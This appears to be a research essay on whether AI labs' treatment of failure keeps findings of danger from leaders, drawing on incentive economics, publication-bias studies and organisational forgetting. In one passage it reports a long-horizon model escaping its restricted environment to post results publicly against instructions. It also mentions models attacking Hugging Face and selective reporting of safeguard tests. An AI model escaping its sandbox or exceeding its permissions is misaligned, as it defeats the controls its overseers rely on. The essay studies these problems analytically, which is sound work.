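| Project's chance of success | Share of projects if the employee works hard | Share if the employee slacks | Expected bonus if nothing is cancelled | Expected bonus if the two weaker kinds are cancelled |
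|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 25% | 80 | 80 |
| 40% | 25% | 25% | 40 | 40 |
| 0% | 25% | 50% | 0 | 40 |

If the employer never cancels a project, someone who works hard earns an average bonus of 50 and someone who slacks earns 30. If it cancels the two weaker kinds of project, the averages are 60 and 50, so the extra bonus for working hard falls from 20 to 10. The employer can't save money by paying less for warnings about hopeless projects, because the people running them would claim to have a 40% chance of success. To bring the extra bonus for working hard back to 20, the employer would have to double both bonuses. A hard worker would then earn an average of 120, compared with 50 when nothing is canceled.

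A cheaper option is to cancel only the hopeless projects. A token payment is then enough to get an honest warning, and employees still earn nearly the full reward for hard work. Levitt and Snyder show that an employer who wants hard work should promise to let some projects continue even when it expects them to lose money.

Applying that advice to dangerous AI systems would be a mistake, because in the model of the firm a bad project harms only the employer. If testers find that an AI system could help someone make a weapon, the lab can't reasonably release it to keep its engineers motivated. It would have to do something else, such as pay more for warnings or accept that people will try a little less hard to finish their projects.

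Some uses of a warning avoid the problem. An employer who hears that a project may fail can license another company's technology as a backup and still let the project run. The employer then learns how the project ends and pays no extra wages for the warning. A lab could likewise start building a second safety filter while its staff finish testing the first. But a report of danger is often valuable because it stops or changes something, and in the model the employer has to pay extra wages for that kind of report.

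Levitt and Snyder had no systematic data to test their predictions and relied on examples. One is the independent auditor, who has no reason to hide bad news because someone else is responsible for it. This supports keeping the people who test a safety filter separate from the people who build it. But they also note that an auditor who later spots a mistake in their own audit has a motive to hide it. A tester who realises that last year's test was too easy has the same motive.

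### Paying people to try things that will probably fail

A lab can also miss a danger because nobody took the risk of looking for it. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, asks how an employer should pay someone to try a new method when a familiar one is available. In each of two periods, the employee can use the familiar method, try the new one or do very little. The new method is at first less likely to succeed than the familiar one, but if it does succeed, it is probably better.

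In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), Ederer and Manso turned this model into a game about prospecting for gold. In one version, the first mountain yields gold half the time. The second has a 35% chance of yielding gold every time, and otherwise never yields any. A player who searches the first mountain twice finds gold once on average. A player who tries the second, and switches to the first if the second is empty, finds gold 0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025 times on average. Exploring the second mountain is slightly better on average, even though the first attempt fails 65% of the time.

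Whether exploring is better for the player depends on the pay scheme. Each find that counted earned 10 nuggets, and searching cost 0.25 on the first mountain and 0.75 on the second. If finds in both periods counted, the first mountain was worth 9.5 nuggets after costs and exploring about 9.1. If only the second period counted, exploring was worth about 5.6, while staying at home and then searching the first mountain was worth about 4.8. All 30 players faced both schemes. Nine explored when both periods counted, and 24 did when only the second counted.

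Manso found that a contract meant to encourage exploration should reward later success but pay nothing extra for early success. Someone who fails and then succeeds should earn more than someone who succeeds and then fails. When the methods are very risky, an early failure can be better evidence that the employee tried something new than two successes in a row, and the employer should then pay a bonus for the failure itself.

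Ederer and Manso also ran larger experiments, in which participants managed a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Participants chose a location, recipe and price, and were given a letter from the previous manager describing a strategy that worked well in the business district. The most profitable location was by the school, but it needed a very different recipe and price. Some participants received a fixed wage, some received half their profits from every round, and others received half their profits from the last ten rounds only.

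Two more groups were on this last scheme, but their game would end if they earned less than 800 francs, the game's currency, in the first ten rounds. One of these groups would receive 250 francs in compensation if that happened.

| Pay scheme | Share at the best location in the final round | Share of choices in the first ten rounds away from the business district |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
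| Half of all profits | 40% | 51% |
| Half of profits from the last ten rounds | 80% | 82% |
| The same, with a threat of ending the game | 45% | 47% |
| The same threat, with compensation | 65% | 59% |

The threat removed most of the benefit of tolerating early failure. Compensation restored some of it, though the evidence is weaker. The final-round figures leave out people whose game had ended. When Ederer and Manso compared everybody's choice just after the first ten rounds, the difference between the two threatened groups could easily have been due to chance. They also point out that participants could pass the 800-franc threshold without exploring. A threat aimed only at people who made no effort might not have had the same effect.

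Another possible explanation is that participants took the pay scheme as a hint about the best strategy. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 people two of the schemes and rolled a die to decide which one each person got. Of those whose pay depended on the last ten rounds, 69% chose the best location, compared with 39% of those whose pay depended on every round. The scheme therefore seems to have changed what people did through its incentives, not by hinting at a strategy.

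Participants earned about $24 on average, and the computer recorded every loss. The experiment is therefore good evidence that punishing early failure makes people stick to what they know, but it doesn't show whether they would also conceal bad results. Sticking to familiar methods could still leave a lab's leaders ignorant of a danger, even if nobody withholds a report, because staff may never find it. For example, an evaluator who has to show results every month may keep running standard tests instead of spending the month on an unusual one that will probably find nothing.

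### Tolerant and strict funding for scientists

The best evidence from real careers comes from biology, where *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding scientists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) typically supports researchers for five years and renews their appointments at least once. It lets researchers change direction and gives those it drops two more years of funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, pays for specific projects with results agreed in advance, reviews them more often and is less forgiving of failure.

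The geneticist Mario Capecchi's experience shows what strict funding can discourage. In 1980 the NIH gave him a grant for three projects but advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. Capecchi later wrote that he would have lost his funding if he had not obtained strong data in time. The work succeeded, and he shared a Nobel prize for it in 2007. Most scientists would presumably have followed the advice, and we don't hear much about those who ignored similar advice and failed.

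Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and who mostly had to rely on funders such as the NIH. They dropped people with no good match in the other group, then gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists before their appointment.

The HHMI appointment was associated with 39% more publications and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. HHMI scientists also changed topics more and worked on newer ones. The extra output did not appear until four or five years after the appointment, so a funder that judged the scientists after two or three years would not have seen it.

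HHMI chooses scientists it expects to do brilliant work, which makes it hard to tell how much of the difference its funding caused. Azoulay and colleagues respond that the appointed scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than any of the scientist's earlier ones. The programme should produce more flops if it encouraged risky projects, but not if it merely selected better scientists. This argument is reasonable, though the scientists also published more papers of every kind, so some of the extra flops may reflect higher output.

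The difference in funding also complicates the comparison. HHMI funding was generous, and its scientists did not publish more papers per dollar than those with NIH grants. The change in their choice of topics is harder to explain by money alone, but the panel that selected them may have been good at spotting people about to try something new. The study makes it likely that tolerant funding encourages excellent scientists to explore, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

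These scientists all worked in a system that rewards publication, and a study of published papers cannot show the experiments they never wrote up. People with secure funding may take more risks and still leave their failures unpublished.

### Does tolerance protect weak work?

Tolerating failure can, on its own, protect poor performance. In the lemonade experiment, people on a fixed wage could fail without losing anything, but they put in less effort, spending an average of 24 seconds on each round's decisions. Those whose pay depended on the last ten rounds spent an average of 31 seconds. They did better because they could fail safely at first and then gain from what they had learned.

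Exploration is also not always worth encouraging. In a version of the gold game where the second mountain had only a 5% chance of being rich, the owner of the gold would have earned more by paying players for finds in both periods. A lab that funded every unlikely idea for years would waste a lot of computing power. In Manso's model, the threat of dismissal discourages both slacking and exploring. Which effect matters more depends on whether the employee is more tempted to do nothing or to stick with the familiar method.

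HHMI dealt with this by being patient for a limited time. About 16% of its scientists lost their appointment at the first review, and 28% of the rest lost theirs at the second. The second review depended much more on what they had achieved. An AI lab could similarly judge a research team over several years and stop funding it if its work produced nothing, without penalising anyone for a single failed training run.

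Leaders can be lenient towards people who report a failure without ignoring poor work. In Levitt and Snyder's contract, people who succeed still earn more than people who warn of a failure. The reporting rule also allows some penalty for a reported failure, as long as hiding it would leave the person worse off. Leaders can therefore be demanding and still hear bad news, but they can't treat someone who reported a failure the same way as someone who concealed one.

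### Can leaders keep the promise?

A bigger difficulty is that staff have to believe the promise of leniency before they report. Once they have reported, leaders know which project is in trouble and who runs it, and have much less reason to keep their word. They may sincerely think the team needs new management. Even without a penalty, staff can lose a year's work and the prospect of a promotion if leaders cancel the project, so R is rarely zero.

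This promise matters in both models. In Manso's model, an employer who can promise pay only for the current period cannot offer the best contract for exploration, and sometimes cannot get anyone to explore at all. In Levitt and Snyder's model, an employer who can't commit to leaving some weak projects alone may do better not to seek early warnings, because the loss of effort would outweigh the value of the information. For an AI lab, that would mean choosing not to find out about some problems.

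Bank of America had trouble making such a promise convincing. According to Manso, it set aside 25 branches for testing new products and told the team running the tests to expect 30% of its experiments to fail. Only 10% failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that if it had too many failures, "we just won't be accepted". The bank's executives considered raising the target to 40%, but the team was evidently more worried about its reputation among colleagues than about the target.

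Leaders can make a promise more credible by giving up some control. Levitt and Snyder show that an employer can sometimes do as well by letting the employee decide whether to cancel a project, with the same payments for success and for stopping early. A lab could let the team that finds a problem pause its own training run, though someone else would still need the power to stop a dangerous run if the team did not. Leaders could also offer formal protection, such as the immunity that aviation gives some people who report their own mistakes.

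Manso recommends combining stock options that take years to vest with severance pay and protection from dismissal. Long vesting encourages people to take risks if they can fail early, keep their jobs and still collect the reward for later success. AI labs already give many of their researchers equity that vests over time, but without severance pay and job protection it could have the opposite effect. If a failure could get researchers dismissed before their shares vest, reporting it puts those shares at risk, and they stand to lose more as the company's value rises.

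## Failed experiments and findings of danger: which bad results get reported

The argument's fourth premise is that results about danger pass through the same people and channels as other bad results, so punishing failure suppresses both. This is plausible when safety staff have to report their own failures, such as a filter that does not work. It is less plausible when an evaluator finds a dangerous ability in somebody else's model, because the finding is a success for the evaluator. Labs have published both kinds of bad news since 2025, and some of it delayed a launch or embarrassed the company. Outsiders can't tell how much bad news was never published or never reached the labs' own leaders.

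### Who gains from a bad result

Bad results differ in whom they help and whom they hurt:

| Result | Who looks good | Who looks bad |
|---|---|---|
| A new training method does not help | Usually nobody | The researchers who proposed it |
| A model has a dangerous ability | The evaluators who found it, and perhaps the model's builders | Perhaps nobody, but the launch may be late |
| Testers get past a safety filter | The testers | The people who built the filter |
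| An old safety test was too easy | Usually nobody | The evaluators who designed it |

An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability can build a career on it, even if the finding infuriates the sales team, but gets no such reward for admitting that last year's test was too easy. According to the reporting rule, punishing that admission also does the most harm, because few other people could discover the test's weakness.

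Even an evaluator who is keen to report a finding can't ensure that it reaches the lab's leaders. It goes first to a manager, who may also be responsible for meeting the launch date. OpenAI merged its safety organisation into research in July 2026, so whoever leads research there presumably cares about both safety findings and launch dates.

A lab's leaders have mixed motives too. A dangerous ability shows customers and investors how powerful a model is, so a lab's warnings may not always be disinterested. But Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cites a report by The Information that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about catastrophe.

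Evaluators who benefit from alarming discoveries are less likely to stay silent about them, but they may also exaggerate them, for instance by trying hundreds of prompts and describing only the worst answer. That answer can show what a model is able to do, but it is poor evidence of how often the model does it. Executives who notice the exaggeration may start to discount everything the evaluators tell them.

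### Reporting the best of many attempts

Staff can mislead their leaders without falsifying anything, by trying something many times and reporting only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) documented this kind of selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, the LMArena leaderboard where Meta's customised Llama 4 model had scored so well. A few companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

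A model's score comes from a limited number of votes, so it depends partly on luck. The highest of several scores therefore tends to be too high, even if every version is equally good. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four models from other companies or groups in between. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

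The margins of error for the identical copies were about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, a company that submitted 27 identical copies could expect the best one to score about 20 points too high by luck alone. Real versions differ in quality, so picking the best raises the score further, and that part of the gain reflects a real difference in quality.

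Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, and had questioned how rarely the leaderboard showed those models to voters. They had a motive to criticise it, but simple statistics shows that the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate how good the winner is. Developers can reasonably pick the version that scores best, but it is a mistake to report the score that decided the choice, since a fresh test of that version would remove the bias.

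The same mistake could make a safeguard look better than it is. Suppose a team builds ten versions of a filter, none of them good enough, and each has a 20% chance of passing a short test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 89%. If the team reports only that version, whoever approves the launch sees a success, and the team may believe it has found the version that works. Chatbot Arena measures popularity, so the study does not show whether labs do this with safety tests.

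### How small omissions add up

A result may pass through several managers before it reaches the chief executive. If five managers in a row each pass on 90% of the bad news they hear, the share that arrives is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

If bad news passes through five managers in turn and each passes on 90% of what they hear, the chief executive misses 41% of it, even though each manager can fairly claim to be candid. With two managers, the chief executive would miss 19%.

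Softening adds up in the same way. Suppose an evaluator rates a danger at 10 out of 10, and each of five managers in turn reports it as 10% less serious than they were told. The chief executive hears a rating of 5.9. If leaders delay a launch for any rating above 7, the fourth manager's report is already too low to cause a delay.

If five people in turn each spend four days checking a result, they will hold it for 20 days, which is too late if the launch is in two weeks. Checking a surprising result is reasonable, so none of them need feel they are hiding anything.

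The 59% figure assumes that the five managers drop bad news independently of one another. If all five would leave out the same tenth, the first would remove it and the other four would pass on the rest, so 90% would arrive. But managers may find the most serious news hardest to deliver. If each passes on only 70% of it, 17% arrives.

A second reporting route can prevent much of this loss. If an evaluator can also send a finding through a separate chain with the same 59% chance of success, the finding has an 83% chance of arriving by at least one of them. OpenAI's formal route, from testers to the Safety Advisory Group and then the chief executive, has few steps on paper, so it probably loses less than an ordinary reporting line, though it can only pass on what the testers write down.

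### Results that nobody writes up

People leave out disappointing results even when nobody threatens them. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) traced 221 survey experiments run through a single American programme. The programme archived its studies, so Franco and her colleagues could look for the unpublished ones and ask the researchers what had happened. Reviewers had approved every study in advance, so poor design is unlikely to explain why some went unpublished.

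Researchers published about 60% of the studies that mostly supported their hypotheses, but only 20% of those that mostly did not. They never wrote up 65% of the unsuccessful studies. Once someone had written a paper, its chance of publication did not clearly depend on the result, so most of the unsuccessful studies that went unpublished were dropped before a journal editor saw them.

Franco and colleagues received detailed explanations from 26 people who had not written up a result that failed to support their hypothesis (a null result). Fifteen believed that null results had no chance of publication, and nine had moved on to other projects. The other two eventually published papers supporting their original idea, using smaller and less representative samples.

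None of these explanations involves punishment. Even in a lab with kind leaders, some failed experiments would presumably go unreported, because researchers have more exciting things to do than write up a method that did not work.

Researchers report more disappointing results when they commit to a study plan before they know the outcome. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone has the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less selective publication, fewer false positives or both could explain the gap. Researchers may also choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt,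 so the format probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

A lab's tests for dangerous abilities are sometimes more like registered reports than ordinary papers. When a published policy requires a test before launch, colleagues expect a result and will notice if it is missing, whereas nobody expects one from a researcher who spends three weeks on a new safeguard idea and then gives up. This is a reason to think that findings of danger from scheduled tests are reported more often than failed experiments, regardless of how leaders treat the people involved.

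### Safety researchers who published their own failures

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, reported one of the best-known negative results in AI safety. They had tried to make practical use of sparse autoencoders, tools that try to break a model's internal activity into separate concepts that people can understand. The team had invested heavily in this field and had reason to hope the tools would prove useful. It tested whether they helped to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised with tricks the detector had not seen before. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are much simpler detectors trained directly on the model's internal activity. The team decided to put less effort into basic research on sparse autoencoders.

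The response was friendly, even from critics. Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiments revealed more about the limits of interpretability in general than about this tool, but was grateful that the team had done them. A moderator featured the post partly because it reported negative results. The team had published informally because it did not think the material would make a good paper, and without that option it might not have published the results at all.

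Others had found it harder to give up on the method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) noted that the literature contained "surprisingly few negative results" of this kind. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that promising results had repeatedly fooled them at first. The improvements disappeared when they compared the autoencoders with a strong alternative, which discouraged them because they had wanted the method to do better. A year later, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) described a growing number of negative results. Earlier researchers may have left their failures unpublished, or may not have run such demanding comparisons.

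This case shows that safety researchers sometimes report their own failures. However, the disappointing method was a research tool, and no launch depended on it. The team also had a useful finding to report, that linear probes worked well and needed little compute. A team whose filter already protects a released product would have much more to lose by reporting that it failed.

Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapon filters had been off for some users is closer to that situation. About 50,000 contractors had access during the 11 months and generated roughly 133 million exchanges, according to Constantin. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging, so nobody could have found suspicious exchanges without searching the raw transcripts. Anthropic later had one of its models do this. Staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that didn't come from Anthropic's own teams or from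 deliberate attempts to break the safeguards, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Without logs, outsiders were presumably unlikely to discover this failure. Anthropic disclosed it anyway, and added that finding it made it more likely that other, similar problems existed. This is some of the best public evidence against the fourth premise, but it is limited because Anthropic has not had to show how many employees knew about the gap before April 2026, or whether any of them hesitated to mention it. Anthropic's February report had not treated the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, which looks more like a failure to recognise the problem than a decision to hide it.

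OpenAI has also reported, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), that its evaluations missed some behaviors of a model designed to work alone for long periods. Staff had told the model to post some results only on Slack, their internal chat service. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted them on a public website, because the task instructions said to.

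OpenAI paused staff access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, added better monitoring and restored limited access. It published the account several weeks later, so the public heard about the failure and the repair together. A company can announce a failure it has fixed much more easily than one it can't fix. The delay may have been sensible, since describing an open security hole helps attackers. But if labs usually wait for a repair, their published failures will make problems look more fixable than they are.

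### Findings of danger that affected decisions

Findings of danger have sometimes led labs to make expensive decisions. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra. Axios called the pause possibly the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of concerns about its cyber abilities. In September OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after alignment tests. Someone must have given leaders unwelcome test results in time for them to act.

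Both decisions came after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Public scrutiny may make leaders more willing to listen and make it easier for evaluators to speak up. The decisions are therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI handled findings of danger before the attack, when executives were telling worried employees that tests had to move quickly.

Anthropic also raised its overall estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Misaligned here means acting against what a reasonable person, or the model's developers, would accept. Constantin notes that Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

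Anthropic had let one of its models, with access to internal messages and documents, review a draft of the report. The review described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. This suggests that at least some staff could argue for a worse rating. The evidence is limited, though, because senior people have less to fear than junior ones, and because Anthropic made the reviewer.

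### What the public versions left out

The same Anthropic report contains a good example of softening. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

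A speed-up of 1.97 is below two, so the public sentence could be accurate and still give readers the wrong impression. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had also doubted the February report, writing in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the evidence in the original version would probably not have persuaded it that the risk was very low.

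Anthropic's private report included the uncertainty, and the people who approved the public wording presumably knew about it, so leaving it out of the public version is not a sign that staff were afraid to report it.

Commercial secrecy probably explains much of what Anthropic withheld. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated reason that the details could help other developers move faster. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review but made no redactions. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment, it would have had at least as much reason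 to censor a review about misalignment.

METR had a similar experience with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk of AI agents going out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

One of Anthropic's redactions is harder to explain by competition. The company removed an entire incident from its August report. The AI-written review of the report criticised the removal, describing the incident as among the most informative about the models' alignment and arguing that Anthropic could have published a less detailed version. It also called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published these criticisms and accepted that they were fair, according to Constantin, but released the report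 without fully addressing them.

The allegations about OpenAI's economic research are more serious, because they concern results that the company may have been reluctant to publish. In December 2025, WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cited four anonymous people who said that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two researchers leaving. One was Tom Cunningham, who left that September and later joined METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Cunningham said the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

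OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. WIRED reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had urged the company to act as a responsible leader and take responsibility for outcomes. Neither statement rules out the allegation, since a company can study more subjects and still hold back findings it dislikes. But the four sources were anonymous and may have included the researchers who left, so readers can't judge how independent their accounts were.

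Even if the allegation is true, the researchers had not failed at anything, and OpenAI's leaders probably knew what they had found. Suppressing the findings would be more likely to discourage later research than to keep leaders uninformed. Most of the social scientists who told Franco and her colleagues why they had not published their null results had given up because they expected rejection. An economist who expects OpenAI to block a study of job losses might likewise choose another subject, and the study would never be done.

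### Do the disclosures count against the argument?

The disclosures are good evidence against the claim that fear keeps nearly all results about danger from a lab's leaders. OpenAI could not have acted on its alignment tests if everyone who saw the results had kept quiet. The disclosures are much weaker evidence about how many results leaders miss, because a lab that published four failures could have had only those four, or forty.

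Franco and colleagues could count the missing studies because they had a nearly complete list of the studies conducted. Outsiders have no such list for the labs. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in the summer of 2026 and disclosed three security incidents. Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether those were the only three, or whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it. The number of runs is useful to know, but Congress still had to ask which models and periods they covered.

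Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reached a similar view of the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He was impressed that Anthropic had revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose, but he qualified this with "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

Some of the published cases fit a pattern in which labs share only the bad news that is easiest to share. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible. OpenAI fixed the problems with its long-running model before describing them, and Google DeepMind's result threatened no product. The failure of Anthropic's bioweapon filters does not fit this pattern, because it was embarrassing, hard for outsiders to detect, and made an earlier safety report look careless. This suggests that labs do sometimes volunteer such failures, but it is one case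 from one company.

Leaders also chose what to tell the public in all of these disclosures, so the disclosures can't show what an evaluator cut from a first draft before any leader saw it. The private version of Anthropic's report gives a rare view of an earlier stage, and it was franker than the public version about the speed of research. If other private reports are similar, more information is lost after findings reach leaders than the argument about punishment implies, but one topic in one report is too little to establish that.

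On this evidence, the fourth premise is too broad. Leaders seem more likely to hear about dangerous abilities found in scheduled tests than about failed experiments, because evaluators benefit from finding those abilities and colleagues are waiting for the results. The premise is more plausible for failed safeguards. It is most plausible for tests that were too easy, because when a model passes a weak test, nobody outside the evaluation team has a reason to look again.

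## Team departures and the loss of knowledge about failures

When a lab removes the people connected with a failure, it can lose what they learned from it. Leaders could then miss a risk even if the team had been candid and nobody else was afraid. Studies of factories, pizza shops and ambulance companies suggest that organisations do forget, although estimates of how quickly vary enormously. Breaking up a whole team is much riskier than ordinary turnover because it may leave nobody who remembers the failure. Some people speak publicly after they leave, but their best-known statements are about priorities and culture and contain little about what failed.

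Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI meant to punish anyone when it dissolved or merged its safety teams. Whatever its reasons, it lost any undocumented knowledge that left with the members.

### Why failures are easy to forget

A failed method may leave only some old files and the memories of whoever tried it, whereas a successful one stays in use in the product, where new staff have to learn its code and somebody notices if it breaks. Franco and colleagues found that social scientists often don't write up their unsuccessful experiments, and researchers hurrying to finish a new model may have even less time to do so.

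Even a good write-up leaves things out. For example, the builders of a safety filter might try five designs before one works, then describe only the fifth in their report. They know that the second design seemed to work until testers switched to another language, and that an odd-looking check in the final code prevents that failure. A newcomer who removes the check to make the filter faster will bring the failure back. Some of the builders' knowledge is also tacit, meaning they use it but cannot fully put it into words, such as a sense of which test scores look too good.

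In *Organizational Forgetting in Higher Education*, Sune and Fernandez (2009) interviewed lecturers about 33 changes of staff in one university department. New lecturers spent about four times as long as usual preparing classes in their first semester and needed at least three semesters to become expert. Departures were less disruptive in courses whose coordinator had written down the rules, notes and exercises, and more disruptive where each lecturer specialised in a different part of the subject. These were people's own estimates from a single department, but the result is unsurprising. It suggests that AI labs could easily lose knowledge about failed safeguards when staff leave, because that knowledge is likely to be both specialised and poorly documented.

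Fear of punishment can increase the knowledge lost when a team leaves. It discourages people from writing about failures, because a written account is also evidence against its author. Suppose a team has written down 40% of what it learned from its failures. If everyone leaves, the lab keeps at most that 40%. If earlier demotions had made the team cautious and it had written down only 20%, the lab would keep half as much. Colleagues wouldn't notice the difference while the team was still there, because they could ask its members.

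### How fast organisations forget

Economists usually describe *organisational forgetting* with a simple model:

knowledge next month = retained share × knowledge this month + new learning

An organisation that retains 95% of its knowledge each month and learns nothing new has 54% left after a year (0.95^12). If it instead learns one unit a month, its knowledge levels off at 20 units, where the 5% it loses each month equals the unit it gains. With 90% retention the limit is 10 units, so doubling the rate of loss halves the limit.

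In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard estimated how much production experience Lockheed retained while building the L-1011, an airliner of which it made 250 between 1970 and 1984. Aircraft factories normally need less labour per plane as they gain practice, and Lockheed's 112th plane took about a sixth as many hours as its first. After that the hours rose again. Production had swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and Benkard argued that Lockheed lost experience through layoffs and turnover and had to train new people when orders recovered. A model without forgetting fitted the record badly, and adding forgetting removed more than three-quarters of the unexplained variation. The best estimate was that Lockheed retained 96% of its experience from month to month, or 61% over a year.

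A union agreement probably increased the loss. Senior workers had first claim on vacancies and could displace junior colleagues during layoffs, so a single opening could move up to ten people into different jobs. An organisation can therefore lose experience when people change jobs internally, as could happen at an AI lab that reassigns a safety team's members without dismissing anyone.

Estimates of knowledge loss in other industries range from almost total to almost none. Darr, Argote and Epple followed 36 pizza shops in Pennsylvania for a year and a half and found that knowledge disappeared rapidly (*The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, 1995). Sune and Fernandez report the pizza shop estimate as 47.4% retained after one month, which would leave about a tenth after three. But *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* found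 virtually no loss over seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm.

Even the best-known case of organisational forgetting is in doubt. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War, and concluded that the yards' knowledge faded quickly. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used records in the National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting, possibly zero. Sune and Fernandez report that the original study also found no effect of staff turnover on the yards' productivity, and that Argote and her colleagues thought the way the yards were organised might have protected them.

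The clearest evidence that departures cause organizations to forget comes from ambulance companies. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (2011), Brachet and David separated the effect of turnover from that of individuals' skills fading. Both contributed to forgetting, but the effect of turnover was twice as large.

An AI lab probably resembles the engineering firm more than the pizza shops, because its researchers are highly trained and much of their work exists as code and documents. This makes a rapid, general loss of knowledge less likely. However, all these studies measured how well organisations did their regular work, and none tested whether anyone remembered why an abandoned idea had failed. A lab might get steadily better at training models, which its staff practise all the time, and still forget why a safeguard failed two years ago.

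### Losing a whole team at once

Suppose eight people know why a safeguard failed, and each has a 30% chance of leaving over the next two years. If they leave independently of one another, the chance that all eight go is 0.3 to the eighth power, or about 1 in 15,000, so someone who remembers the failure will almost certainly remain. If leaders remove the whole team at once, no one who remembers it will be left.

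Removing whole teams can be the main danger even if a lab rarely does it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that leaders remove all eight people, and otherwise each has a 22% chance of leaving. Any one person's chance of leaving is still 30%, but the chance of losing everybody has risen from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 10. A lab's overall retention rate is therefore a poor guide to how much knowledge of its failures it keeps. Two labs could both keep 70% of their staff and differ more than a thousandfold in their risk of losing everyone who understood a particular problem.

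Ordinary turnover is more likely to erase knowledge of a failure when few people have it. If only two people understand the failure and each independently has a 30% chance of leaving, there is a 9% chance that both leave. *Collective turnover*, a review that combined 159 studies, found evidence that turnover is contagious, so one departure may encourage others.

Many of the people responsible for safety at OpenAI left or changed roles within a year. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* lists five senior employees, besides Sam Altman, among the original members of the Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI announced in May 2024. By April 2025, only two of them were still in the same or similar roles. The Preparedness team had also changed heads twice within about 16 months of its creation. OpenAI moved the first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on reasoning.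 The second, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, went back to writing code as an intern on a healthcare team.

Both men had moved to other work at OpenAI, so colleagues could presumably still consult them, but only if they knew whom to ask. A former employee told Obsolete that details about safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. That is one anonymous person's experience, and OpenAI had evidently thought about the problem, since its spokesperson said the Safety Advisory Group's one-year terms were meant to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with fresh perspectives.

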